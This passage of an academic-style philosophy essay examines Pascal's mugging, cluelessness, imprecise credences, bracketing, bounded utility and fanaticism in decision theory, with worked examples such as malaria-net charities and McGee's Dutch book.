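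For mirrored possibilities, the result depends on which states they occur in. If paying and refusing would bring the same enormous reward in every state, the rewards drop out, the difference is −5, and the agent keeps her money. If only paying is rewarded in some states and only refusing in others, the differences are gains and losses of 2ⁿ, less the five dollars. The agent then faces the mirrored gamble, and the sum is undefined. Hiller and Hasan's pairs, such as the one with the two sinks, are often of this second kind.

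Their dialogue ends with a better case for Colyvan's method. Pascal has paid a million rubles to play a game in St. Petersburg that pays 2ⁿ rubles for n heads before the first tails, and he won only four rubles. The expected payoff is infinite because each possible number of heads adds half a ruble. But he now thinks that after fifty heads in a row he would suspect that he was mad or living in a faulty simulation, and he wonders whether the reward would then depend on the coin at all. If he would be equally likely to get those rewards without playing, and in the same states, they cancel when he compares playing with not playing. The remaining outcomes, those with fewer than fifty heads, have a total expected value of 25 rubles.

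Colyvan's method sometimes gives no answer even where the answer seems obvious. Martin Peterson describes two games that offer a round of the St. Petersburg game as a bonus, one with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 1/8. The first looks better. But if the bonus has infinite value, the difference between the games is +∞ in one state and −∞ in another, and these have no sum. Vallentyne and Lauwers strengthen the method by using the weak expectation of the difference between two acts. In *Flummoxing expectations*, Wilkinson (2024) argues that the proposed extensions of expected utility still often give no answer when the correct ranking is intuitively clear.

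### Symmetric gambles

*Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) gives the most direct support for cancellation. Under one of its principles, replacing every outcome with its opposite, so that a gain of 4 becomes a loss of 4, reverses the ranking of any two gambles. This replacement changes neither the mirrored gamble nor getting zero for certain, so if either were better than the other, it would also have to be worse. Goodsell assumes that of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good, so the mirrored gamble must be exactly as good as zero.

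This argument doesn't depend on the order of addition, so the agent need not worry about shifted matchings. Goodsell also assumes that making every outcome worse makes a gamble worse, so paying five dollars for the mirrored gamble is worse than keeping the money. He also shows that Easwaran's methods leave some symmetric gambles without a value, and that his own principles, together with a continuity assumption, imply Colyvan's theory.

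The principles also give values to gambles that are not symmetric. In the alternating St. Petersburg gamble, the payoff is (−2)ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the running total switches between −1 and 0. The gamble amounts to a half chance of −2 and a half chance of the same gamble with every payoff doubled and reversed. If its value is v, then

v = ½(−2) + ½(−2v) = −1 − v,

which gives v = −1/2. With the continuity assumption, the Pasadena game gets ln 2. So does Paul Bartha's Arroyo game, which has the same series of terms as the Pasadena game but no weak expectation.

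Goodsell proves that an agent can accept or reject his principles without contradicting a standard set of axioms. The assumption that any two gambles are comparable is strong for gambles like these, and Luc Lauwers has shown that it conflicts with constructive mathematics, which accepts only objects that one can construct. Goodsell's framework also assumes that a gamble's value depends only on the probabilities of its outcomes, not on the states in which they occur. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues dispute this, as do Lauwers and Vallentyne in later work.

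Even an agent who accepts all of it needs the two sides to match exactly. Vallentyne and Lauwers multiply the winning payoffs in the Pasadena game by 1.01 and leave the losing ones unchanged, and the weak expectation rises from ln 2 to infinity. In the mirrored gambles, the effect of a small mismatch depends on how fast the stakes grow. Suppose every gain is one part in a million larger than its mirror loss. With stakes of 1.5ⁿ, this adds 0.0000015 to the value of paying, which is negligible next to five dollars. With stakes of 2ⁿ, each pair adds half a millionth, and infinitely many pairs add up to more than any price the mugger could ask.

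## Decisions in which the two sides are not mirror images

In most of the examples so far, the agent could find the remainder by subtracting one probability from another. In real decisions, she often has serious reasons to expect an act to do great good and serious reasons of a different kind to expect it to do great harm, with no idea how to compare them. She then can't say that the two sides cancel, and she has no definite remainder to act on. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*, in contrast to helping the old lady across the road, where every story has an exact counterpart.

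### Malaria nets

Greaves gives three conditions for complex cluelessness about a choice between acts A and B:

- The agent has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of B.
- She also has some reasons to think that the consequences of B would tend to be substantially better than those of A.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

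Her main example comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. When she was writing, charity evaluators consistently ranked the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets, near the top. The standard calculation counts the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent, and values each death prevented by what the child gains from living about sixty more years. It leaves out the effects on everyone else, which may well be larger in total.

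Saving a child adds one person to the population for those sixty years, and the child may later have children too, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Even if we knew that the population would grow, we would not know whether that was good. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, lists considerations on both sides. A growing population puts pressure on other species and may make it harder to reduce poverty. But larger populations seem to produce more inventions, and an extra life worth living may be good in itself. Greaves also mentions the political scientist Emily Clough's worry that when foreign donors pay for health services, governments may provide less and citizens may demand less of them.

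Swapping "help" and "walk on" turned each story about the old lady into its counterpart, but no such swap turns the argument that the world has too many people into the argument that it has too few. The first argument relies on evidence about species loss and the second on evidence about inventions, so new evidence could strengthen one without affecting the other. This is why Greaves does not apply the principle of indifference to such decisions.

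Mogensen recounts an example from the philosopher James Joyce that helps distinguish symmetry from ignorance. Someone draws a coin with a black side and a grey side at random from an urn. You know that for every coin in the urn that favours grey, another favours black by the same amount, but you know nothing else about the drawn coin's bias. Your credence that it will land grey should then be exactly one half. The donor is more like someone who has the coin but doesn't know which coins the urn contained.

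### Imprecise credences

An orthodox Bayesian would tell the donor to settle on some credence anyway and maximise expected utility. Greaves allows that this may be the right answer, but she explores another, in which the donor has *imprecise credences*. We represent the donor's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one, and include every function that the evidence does not rule out in favour of another. The donor's credence that the population will grow might then cover the whole range from 0.3 to 0.8, with no single value as a best guess.

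In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) think that giving each function a weight and taking the average borders on incoherence, because someone who finds it arbitrary to choose a precise credence should find precise weights arbitrary too. They also argue that an agent who knows she has overlooked some possibilities should have a wide range of credences, since there is no principled way to decide how much probability to reserve for them.

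An agent with many probability functions has many expected utilities for each act, so she needs a new rule for choosing. Greaves considers three:

- **Liberal:** an act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected utility on every function in the set.
- **Restrictive:** an act is permissible only if no other act has a higher expected utility on any function in the set.
- **Supervaluational:** an act is definitely permissible if it does at least as well as every alternative on every function, and definitely impermissible if something beats it on each function. Otherwise, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is permissible.

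Suppose the agent facing the mugger can say only that the remainder, p − q, lies between −10⁻²² and 10⁻²². With a stake of 10³⁰, the remote possibilities contribute anything from −10⁸ to 10⁸ to the value of paying, which still costs five. The table compares her with an agent who is sure the remainder is zero and one who is sure it is positive.

| Remainder | Advantage of paying | Liberal | Restrictive | Supervaluational |
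|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| −10⁻²² to 10⁻²² | −100,000,005 to 99,999,995 | either | neither | indeterminate |
| 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻²² | 999,995 to 99,999,995 | pay | pay | pay |

The range in the middle row is centred on zero, but it does not have the same effect as exact cancellation, which would leave the five dollars to decide the matter. With the imprecise remainder, the liberal criterion permits either choice until the price reaches 100 million, when it requires the agent to refuse. If the mugger asked for five million, for example, the advantage of paying would run from −105 million to 95 million, and either choice would still be permitted.

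Imprecision also makes her less sensitive to weak evidence. If the mugger's promise raised the remainder by 10⁻²⁴ on every function, an agent who had started at exactly zero would have to pay, because the increase is worth a million. For the imprecise agent, the advantage of paying would range from −99,000,005 to 100,999,995, so she could still refuse. The mugger also can't force her to pay by promising more, as long as some of her functions still make the remainder negative. But the liberal criterion also permits her to hand over her savings, which defenders of the pairing reply want to show would be a mistake.

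The width of the range matters only if the stake is large enough. At a stake of 10²², the remote possibilities contribute between −1 and 1, so she should keep her five dollars under all three criteria.

Greaves judges the criteria by whether they explain the discomfort people feel in such decisions. Under the liberal criterion, the agent may simply pick. But Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay in the old story, could also have simply picked, and most people feel no discomfort when choosing between two equally good options. Under the restrictive criterion, everything the agent can do is wrong, and if that is all there is to say, she might again just pick. Greaves finds the supervaluational criterion more promising. Under it, the agent wants to do what is permissible and has to do something definite, but there is no definite fact about which acts are permissible.

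### Wishes and lives

Mogensen argues that the liberal criterion, which he calls the maximality rule, is too plausible to rule out. He applies it to a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500, while GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity saves a young child's life for about $4,500.

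The risk of human extinction can change the result of that comparison. Mogensen cites an estimate by Bostrom that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. A change of 10⁻¹⁶ in the risk is then worth one life, the same as the donation saves by protecting a child. Bednets affect population, the environment and the pace of invention, so they probably make some difference to the risk of extinction, but nobody knows in which direction. If the donor's set includes even one function on which the donation raises the risk by slightly more than 10⁻¹⁶, and nothing else offsets the increase, Make-A-Wish can be the better choice on that function. The maximality rule then permits her to give to either charity.

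Mogensen can't prove that his donor's credences must be so spread out. He admits that we have no workable theory of which functions belong in the set, and that he relies largely on intuition. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues against the most extreme version of the view, on which an agent with no relevant evidence has credences spread over everything from 0 to 1. One of her objections is that such an agent cannot learn from experience in certain cases. For example, evidence that makes a claim a thousand times more likely relative to its denial raises a credence of one in a million to about one in a thousand. But the agent's set also contains every smaller credence, so the updated set still stretches from 0 to 1. This objection does not affect the agent with a remainder between −10⁻²² and 10⁻²², because that range is extremely narrow. Mogensen's donor also needs only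 a narrow range at Bostrom's exchange rate.

The maximality rule also has problems. Suppose there are two probability functions. Act A is worth 2 on both, act B is worth 3 on the first and 0 on the second, and act C is worth 0 on the first and 3 on the second. The rule permits A, although it is the best act on neither function. Granting wishes may be like A in the case of the charities, because any function on which bednets do harm through population growth may also favour family planning over granting wishes.

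Adam Elga's example is closer to the pairing problem. Someone offers you two bets in quick succession. One pays $15 if a certain claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if your credence in the claim runs from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range, so the rule lets you decline both. The losses are mirror images, but you don't benefit from their offsetting each other if you assess each bet separately.

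A more cautious rule chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. Mogensen rejects it as too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality. In the mugging, its result would also depend on whether the mugger makes a promise or a threat. With a promise, all the uncertain effects follow from paying, so the worst expected utility of paying is about −10⁸ and that of refusing is 0, and the agent refuses. With a threat, they all follow from refusing, so the worst expected utility of refusing is −10⁸ and that of paying is −5, and she pays. The earlier formula did not distinguish these cases because it used only the difference in utility between the acts.

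Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual ranking of the two charities, and he doesn't conclude that they are equally good choices. But he knows of no decision theory that supports the ranking while giving proper weight to the distant future and to our ignorance about it.

### Setting unclear effects aside

Many people would say that the donor should ignore the effects she can't assess and save the child. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a rule, which they call *bracketing*. Their version of the choice affects a child whom a net would save, a child who would get a wish, and future generations. Saving the first child is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 0.3 after a donation to Make-A-Wish, but anything from 0.3 to 0.8 after a donation for nets.

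The wish is then worth 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. The nets are worth 15 if the chance is 0.3 and −60 if it is 0.8. The maximality rule permits either donation. Bracketing sets aside the effects on future generations, because the donor can't tell which donation is better for them, and compares only the benefits to the two children. It favors the nets, because their benefit is 10 and the wish's is 1.

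The simplest method is to go through the beneficiaries one at a time and remove everyone for whom the comparison is unclear. Kollin and colleagues call this *bottom-up bracketing* and show that it can go badly wrong. In their example, the probability of an event is completely unknown, and the table lists what each of three people would get.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
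| Act A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Act B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Act B is better than act A, by 20 units to 11, whatever happens. But it is unclear which act is better for the second person, or for the third, so bottom-up bracketing removes them both and recommends act A because it gives the first person one more unit. The second and third people are in mirrored positions, and together they are certain to get 10 more units from act B than from act A. Bottom-up bracketing misses this gain because it removes each person separately.

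Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer *top-down bracketing*, which looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. Here the comparison is clear for all three people together, so the method sets nobody aside and favors act B. In the charity case, the largest such group is the two children, and the method still favors the nets.

In the mugging, top-down bracketing can support the pairing reply's conclusion that the agent should keep her five dollars. Suppose we treat the people whom Yudkowsky's mugger threatens as a single beneficiary. If the remainder could be anywhere between −10⁻²² and 10⁻²², it is unclear which act is better for them, so the agent sets them aside and keeps her money. If the remainder is certain to be positive, however small, and the stake makes it worth more than five dollars, paying is clearly better for everyone together, and she must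 pay.

Brian Hedden has argued against principles of this kind. He says that when we can't tell which act is better for someone, the reasons on that person's behalf have not balanced out, so a small benefit to someone else need not decide the matter. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, since on bottom-up bracketing such a person provides no reason either way. Their view is possible, but it treats effects that we can't weigh like effects that cancel exactly. An agent who accepts it gets the practical benefit of cancellation without claiming that p equals q.

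Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Suppose acts A, B and C give one person 3, 2 and 1 units of benefit. C gives a second person 10 more units than A does, while B might greatly help or greatly harm the second person, and nobody knows which. Bracketing ranks A above B and B above C, because it ignores the second person in both comparisons. But A and C can be compared for both people, and C ranks above A because the second person gains 10 while the first loses only 2. An agent with circular preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves her with something worse than she started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her first discard any plan that is clearly worse overall than another plan she could carry through, and then use bracketing only to choose among the rest.

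Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near future, since we are usually more clueless about distant effects. Greaves and William MacAskill hold that no reasonable degree of imprecision would undermine the case for trying to improve the long-term future. Kollin and colleagues think this is overconfident, because such efforts may backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, for instance, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a weapon.

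### Two chairs

If almost every decision is complex, Greaves's argument for exact cancellation will seldom apply. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails. If you help an old lady, she may tell her grandchildren about it to encourage them to be kind. They may then give more to charity as adults, perhaps to the same charities whose long-term effects Greaves finds so hard to assess. Other critics add that seeing someone help a stranger may make people kinder, and that it is much less plausible that it would make them bullies. The possibility that helping spreads kindness therefore has no exact counterpart.

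Some critics support the objection with a choice between two chairs. One chair may be slightly closer and quicker to reach. It may also be nearer to people who could overhear you, or it may look a little older and be more likely to have splinters. These differences are tiny, but if one of them changed the remainder by 10⁻²⁵, it would be worth 100,000 at a stake of 10³⁰.

Greaves's defenders can answer that evidential symmetry depends on what the agent knows. If the chairs look alike at a glance and the agent needs to sit down, she has no reason to expect better long-term results from either, whatever an investigation might find. This is true of someone who hasn't noticed any difference, but a moment's thought is enough to notice one.

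Another answer is to call a choice simple if the net effect of its distant consequences is small compared with that of the immediate ones. But this gives up exact cancellation, and when the stakes are large enough, we need a reason to believe that the net effect is small. We need the same reason to say that she should just sit down because thinking about chairs takes time and will probably not change her mind. Sensible people do behave this way, but if the choice of chair might affect 10³⁰ lives, a few more minutes of thought could be very valuable.

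The objection is stronger if we classify whole decisions as simple or complex than if we classify their individual effects. Reaching the closer chair a second sooner may change who meets whom and which children people conceive. We know that one chair is closer, but that gives us no reason to expect better children from one choice than from the other. The same is true of the old lady's effect on other people's journeys. Greaves's argument can cover these effects even if the influence of kindness needs separate treatment. For the whole decision to count as simple, though, every other effect would have to cancel as well, and Yim's example suggests that this is rare.

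Greaves says that everyday decisions can meet her three conditions. Her examples include choosing a degree course, taking a job, having children and giving up caffeine. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed, and she takes this as a sign that either donors worry too much or her account has missed what makes donors uneasy.

### Disasters on both sides

Public arguments about new technology often pair one possible catastrophe with another. In the 1970s, some people wanted to stop research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. They argued that no benefit could justify the risk, because nobody could show that there was zero probability of an experiment producing something that destroyed our society or even our species. Stich (1978), in *The recombinant DNA debate*, accepted that even a low-risk experiment might end in catastrophe,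 but answered that failing to do the research might lead to one too.

This is a good reply to the argument as its supporters put it. They relied only on the catastrophe having a probability above zero, so any other catastrophe with a probability above zero supports the opposite conclusion equally well, even if the two aren't equally likely. In the same way, if a rival god offers infinite bliss for refusing Pascal's wager, refusing has the same infinite expected value as accepting, however improbable the rival god is.

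But the two catastrophes are not mirror images, because they would have different causes. An organism might escape from a laboratory, or a famine might come that only altered crops could have prevented. Biologists would estimate the chance of the first by studying containment and infection, and the chance of the second by studying climate and plant disease. Suppose they put the chance that the research causes a disaster at 10⁻⁶, and the chance that it prevents one at 10⁻⁷, with eight billion lives at stake in each case. Going ahead would then lead to 7,200 more expected deaths than stopping, a difference in probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷ multiplied by eight billion. With other estimates, stopping the research would lead to more deaths. Stich's reply shows that mere possibility cannot settle the question, but it gives no reason to think that the probabilities are equal.

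Neil Manson (2002) used the same reply against a strong form of the precautionary principle, the idea that we should act against serious environmental threats before we have proof of them. Under the version he called the *catastrophe principle*, we should act against an activity if it might have a catastrophic effect. Manson compared this with Pascal's wager and raised the many-gods objection. He argued that a possible catastrophe doesn't oblige us to adopt a remedy unless we also know that the remedy won't lead to catastrophe. For example, cutting fossil fuel use might prevent disastrous warming, but it might conceivably cause an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war.

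*Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay about Manson's argument, concludes that the principle is still incoherent when limited to remedies that will not cause another catastrophe. If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out a remedy, the limited principle will hardly ever recommend one. If only a likely catastrophe rules one out, the principle's supporters are already comparing probabilities, and they should do the same for the original threat.

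The remote counter-story is much less persuasive once people compare probabilities. Warming caused by burning fuel and a war caused by burning less of it have different causes and different evidence, and nothing about them suggests that they are equally likely. An article from the Cato Institute gives the more ordinary example of nuclear power. Many people fear it because an accident could be catastrophic, but a country that gives it up will probably burn more fossil fuel, which adds to global warming. This is a good reason to consider both risks, but engineers and climate scientists can study them and might find that one is many times greater than the other.

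### A pint for the future of humanity

Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), replaces magic with risks of this more realistic kind. In a pub, a mugger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The mugger says that the brewery that makes the pub's beer is also developing a vaccine, but needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish in time. The mugger therefore argues that the descendant should buy the mugger a pint.

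Pascal assigns a credence of one in a billion to the plague and, if the plague is real, one in a million to the story about the brewery, which gives a joint credence of 10⁻¹⁵. The mugger has shown him an estimate that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early from some other cause, and cuts the figure to a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days per life, that is 2,000 days, although the mugger calculates 200, and Pascal buys the pint.

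The mugger then warns him that small chances of affecting humanity's future will go on determining his choices for the rest of his life. Suppose he is choosing between two shops, and the road to one passes an important diplomatic building. On that road he is slightly more likely to crash into an envoy who is about to secure a treaty that makes nuclear war less likely, so he should use the other shop.

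Pascal answers with a story of his own. The shop near the diplomats has calming blue packaging, and the other has aggressive orange. If he spends his money at the blue shop, it is more likely to stay in business, and a future leader who shops there may be less likely to make a rash and disastrous decision. He admits the two risks are probably not exactly equal, but says they might as well be, since nobody could work out the difference. The mugger replies that having a story for each shop doesn't make the stories equally plausible, and that even the smallest difference is enough to decide between the shops.

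The mugger is right that Pascal's story about packaging does not mirror the envoy story, because it involves different people, different causes and a different chance of success. A true mirror would have the same crash prevent a disaster, perhaps because the envoy was about to start a war. That may be less likely than the original if envoys more often make peace. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, a difference in probability of 10⁻²⁰ between the shops is worth a ten-thousandth of a life, or about two days, which is more than most people would gain from choosing the better supermarket.

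But the mugger also assumes that Pascal can find out which risk is smaller. If Pascal's credences are so imprecise that some of his probability functions favour one shop and some favour the other, the liberal criterion permits him to use either. To conclude that the quality of the groceries determines which shop he should use, he would also have to accept something like bracketing.

Hiller and Hasan's reply needs Balfour's risks to have counterparts, but they do not say which ones do. The best candidates are the effects of Pascal's journey on other drivers. He would delay different strangers on each road, and he has no reason to expect better results from one set of delays than from the other. The envoy is a poor candidate, because Pascal knows which road passes the diplomatic building. The pint is also a poor candidate, because the mugger has told Pascal a story in which buying it saves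 humanity, and nobody has told him one in which buying it does the opposite. Balfour's mugger suggests, as a joke, that Pascal could stop maximising expected utility. Hiller and Hasan do not agree that such cases would be a reason to stop.

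## Bounded utility and ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers think that agents should stop maximising expected utility when the probabilities are tiny. Others would still maximise expected utility but limit how good or bad any outcome can be. An agent who accepts either proposal can refuse the mugger without claiming that his story and its opposite are equally likely. Both proposals have odd consequences, though, and some philosophers would rather accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain.

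### A limit on utility

Suppose no gain or loss can be worth more than B to the agent. The break-even difference between p and q is then at least c/B, however much the mugger promises. If B is a million times the cost of paying, a difference below one in a million can never justify paying. If p is 10⁻²⁰, the agent can therefore refuse without considering mirror possibilities. When p is larger, q only has to roughly match it. If p is one in 10,000, for instance, q can be up to one per cent lower and the agent can still refuse.

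A limit on utility also avoids the problem Yudkowsky's Muggle had with the leverage penalty, because it lets the agent believe the mugger. If the sky opens and she becomes 50 per cent confident that he can save a googolplex people, saving them may be worth half a million times what he is asking, so she pays.

But the limit has to be fairly low. With a limit of 10³⁰, the mugger could still make the earlier offer for which p and q had to match to within five parts in ten billion. Ordinary diminishing returns do not provide a limit. If an agent's utility is the square root of the number of happy days, the mugger can just as easily promise her 10⁶⁰ days instead of 10³⁰.

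Risk aversion may not help. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, discuss Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious agent might value a chance p of gaining V at p²V. This value is still unbounded if V is. In Buchak's theory, it also matters whether the mirror possibility is a loss from paying or a reward for refusing. With this weighting, a gamble with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of gaining V and an equal chance of losing V is worth about −2 × 10⁻²⁰V, because the bad outcome gets extra weight. If the mirror possibility is instead an equally likely reward for refusing, both acts offer the same chance of the same gain, so the choice depends only on the five dollars.

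### McGee's bets

The best technical argument for a limit on utility is that the infinite sums in expected utility then converge to the same value in any order. Since probabilities add up to 1, all the possible gains together add at most B to expected utility, and all the possible losses subtract at most B. De Blanc suggested a bounded utility function for this reason.

McGee (1999), in *An airtight Dutch book*, argued that an agent without a limit on its utility can also accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent finds favourable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, present McGee's version with a coin tossed until it lands tails. Money stands for utility, and a blank cell means the bet is void.

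| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |
| Bet 5 and later | | | | −46 | each positive |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The first bet also loses 1 if tails never comes up, which has a probability of zero. Every bet has a positive expected value, and together these add up to 2, yet an agent who takes all the bets loses 1 whatever happens. This is the problem of shifted matchings again, since the total is 2 if each gain is matched with the loss in the same bet and −1 if it is matched with the loss in the next bet.

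A commenter on the blog post *Trust in Bayes* pointed out that with bounded utilities, the sum of the expected values equals the expected value of the sum. A bound on utility stops the trick because each prize is roughly double the last, so the bookmaker eventually runs out of large enough prizes. The first four bets alone are favorable, since they lose 1 if tails comes within three tosses and win 45 if it comes on the fourth.

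Arntzenius and colleagues deny that the sure loss shows a problem with unbounded utility. They think that Dutch books have no force when they require infinitely many bets, and another of their examples supports this. God chooses one of infinitely many planets, and the angel Gabriel thinks each has only an infinitesimal chance of being chosen. For the nth planet, Satan offers a bet in which Gabriel loses $2 if God chose it and wins $1/2ⁿ otherwise. Gabriel likes each bet, but if he takes them all, he is certain to lose $2 once and win less than $1 in total. Limiting utility would not protect him, since the stakes never exceed $2.

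This seems to me a good reply to McGee, although Gabriel's beliefs are also unusual, since his infinitesimal credences do not add up to 1 in the ordinary way. But the reply does not help an agent who faces a single choice in which the expected utility of paying has no definite value.

### When equal gains and losses do not cancel

The obvious objection to a limit on utility is that some things do not seem to matter less as their number grows. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on badness, because further years of suffering do not seem to matter less than earlier ones.

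A limit on utility also means that a gain and a loss of the same number of lives may not cancel, even if they are equally probable. Suppose an agent's utilities run from 0 to 1,000,000, the current world has a utility of 900,000, and keeping her five dollars is worth 1. An enormous gain in lives can add at most 100,000, but a loss of the same number can subtract nearly 900,000. If each has a probability of 1 in 100,000 after she pays, together they change her expected utility by about −8.

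If the world stood at 100,000 instead, the same pair would be worth about +8, and she should pay. What the world is worth depends partly on how many good lives there have been in places she can't affect, so she might need to know about other galaxies before deciding whether to pay five dollars. Beckstead and Thomas find this sort of dependence implausible. They argue that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would not be trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

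### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, an idea that goes back to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. This proposal leaves the stakes unlimited. With a threshold of one in a million, the mugger's story and its opposite both drop out of the calculation, even if one is a thousand times more likely than the other.

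Near the threshold, however, the rule can turn a near balance into a large imbalance. Suppose p is 1.01 in a million and q is 0.99 in a million, so the true remainder is 0.02 in a million. An agent with a threshold of one in a million ignores q and keeps p, so she acts as though the remainder were about fifty times larger. She therefore still needs very precise probabilities. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Hayden Wilkinson similarly argues that rejecting fanaticism can leave decision makers needing arbitrarily precise probabilities. It is also hard to see why the threshold should be one in a million and not one in two million.

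The rule also depends on how finely the agent describes what might happen. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an offer of ten years of happy life with a probability of one half. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely, so an agent who counts them separately ignores the whole offer. Hiller and Hasan's mugger used the same trick when he divided a blow to the head into quadrillions of possible moments.

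Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, *tail discounting*. The agent ranks an act's possible outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a small fixed share of the probability at each end, and uses that share only to break ties. Dividing an outcome into similar ones then makes no difference, because they stay next to each other in the ranking. The mugger's enormous gain and its mirror loss are at opposite ends of the ranking, so the agent sets both aside.

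Repeated risks are a problem for every version. An agent who ignores a one in ten million chance of disaster may do so ten million times, and the chance of at least one disaster is then about 63 per cent. Yoaav Isaacs has argued that an agent who follows Smith must either take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards or violate dominance, the principle that an act is better if it turns out better whatever happens.

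Kosonen argues that even tail discounting leaves an agent open to a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave her worse off than making none. One reason is that a probability can cross her discounting threshold as she learns more. Suppose a disaster can happen only if a warning light comes on. The light has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming on, and if it does, the disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. Beforehand, the probability of disaster is 1 in 100 million, which is below her threshold, so she would sell her insurance against it for a cent. If the light comes on, the probability rises above her threshold, and she would pay far more to buy the insurance back.

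### Small differences between large probabilities

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real choices rarely involve a tiny probability on one side and certainty on the other. A voter very slightly increases her candidate's already reasonable chance of winning, rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance of victory. Tarsney adds that if history is sensitive enough to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost exactly equal chance of preventing one.

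Suppose two opposite outcomes with equal stakes have probabilities p and q. If p is 0.4 and q is smaller by 10⁻²⁰, both are far too large to ignore, and at a stake of 10³⁰ the difference between them is worth ten billion in expected value. Ignoring small probabilities therefore frees the agent from relying on cancellation only when p and q are both tiny.

A limit on utility handles this pair better, since the remainder can be worth at most 10⁻²⁰ × B. But the limit can also shrink the value of what an agent would give up. In Tarsney's example, an agent thinks the future will probably be very good, so its value is already close to the limit. Saving a life for certain then adds almost nothing to her expected utility, and even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction may outweigh it.

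To be safe in every case, the agent would have to ignore small *remainders*, whatever the size of p and q. Tarsney proves that such a rule gives her cyclic preferences. His proof works for any threshold, but a threshold of one third keeps the table small, with three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Act B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Act C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
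| Act D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each act is better than the one above it in two states and much worse in the third. An agent who won't let a one-third chance of a large loss outweigh a likely small gain prefers B to A, C to B and D to C. But A gives her 4 in every state and D gives her only 3, so she also prefers A to D. With a threshold of one in a million, the example needs a million states and a million steps, but she still ends up with less than she started with.

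The proof assumes only that any outcome could be better, that the agent prefers the better of two guaranteed outcomes, and that her preferences should not be circular. Tarsney admits that someone who ignores differences below 10⁻¹⁵ would need at least 10¹⁵ steps to complete the circle, so nobody could easily exploit her. He still thinks circular preferences are too serious a flaw to accept.

### Arguments for fanaticism

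Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are on your deathbed. God has given you a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. The next ticket gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than one time in 10²¹, and you die that night.

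You could refuse one of the trades, but then at some point no increase in the reward, however large, justifies a tiny extra risk. You could accept them all, which is fanaticism. Or you could deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas think all three responses are implausible and do not say which is correct.

They do offer an argument against refusing. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer can make it save 10,000 instead, but in one per cent of the cases where it would have worked, it will save only 999. This is surely an improvement. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in the bad cases to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people with a probability of 9.9 per cent and nobody otherwise. If every change was an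 improvement, then a large enough increase in the number of people saved justifies the extra risk.

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor choosing between two charities for a gift of $2,000. One would certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria, and the other would spend it on research with a tiny chance of making an enormous number of good lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson argues that if we always reject the second kind of gift, we face consequences worse than fanaticism. His Egyptology objection is that our ranking of the charities may then depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which no donation can affect.

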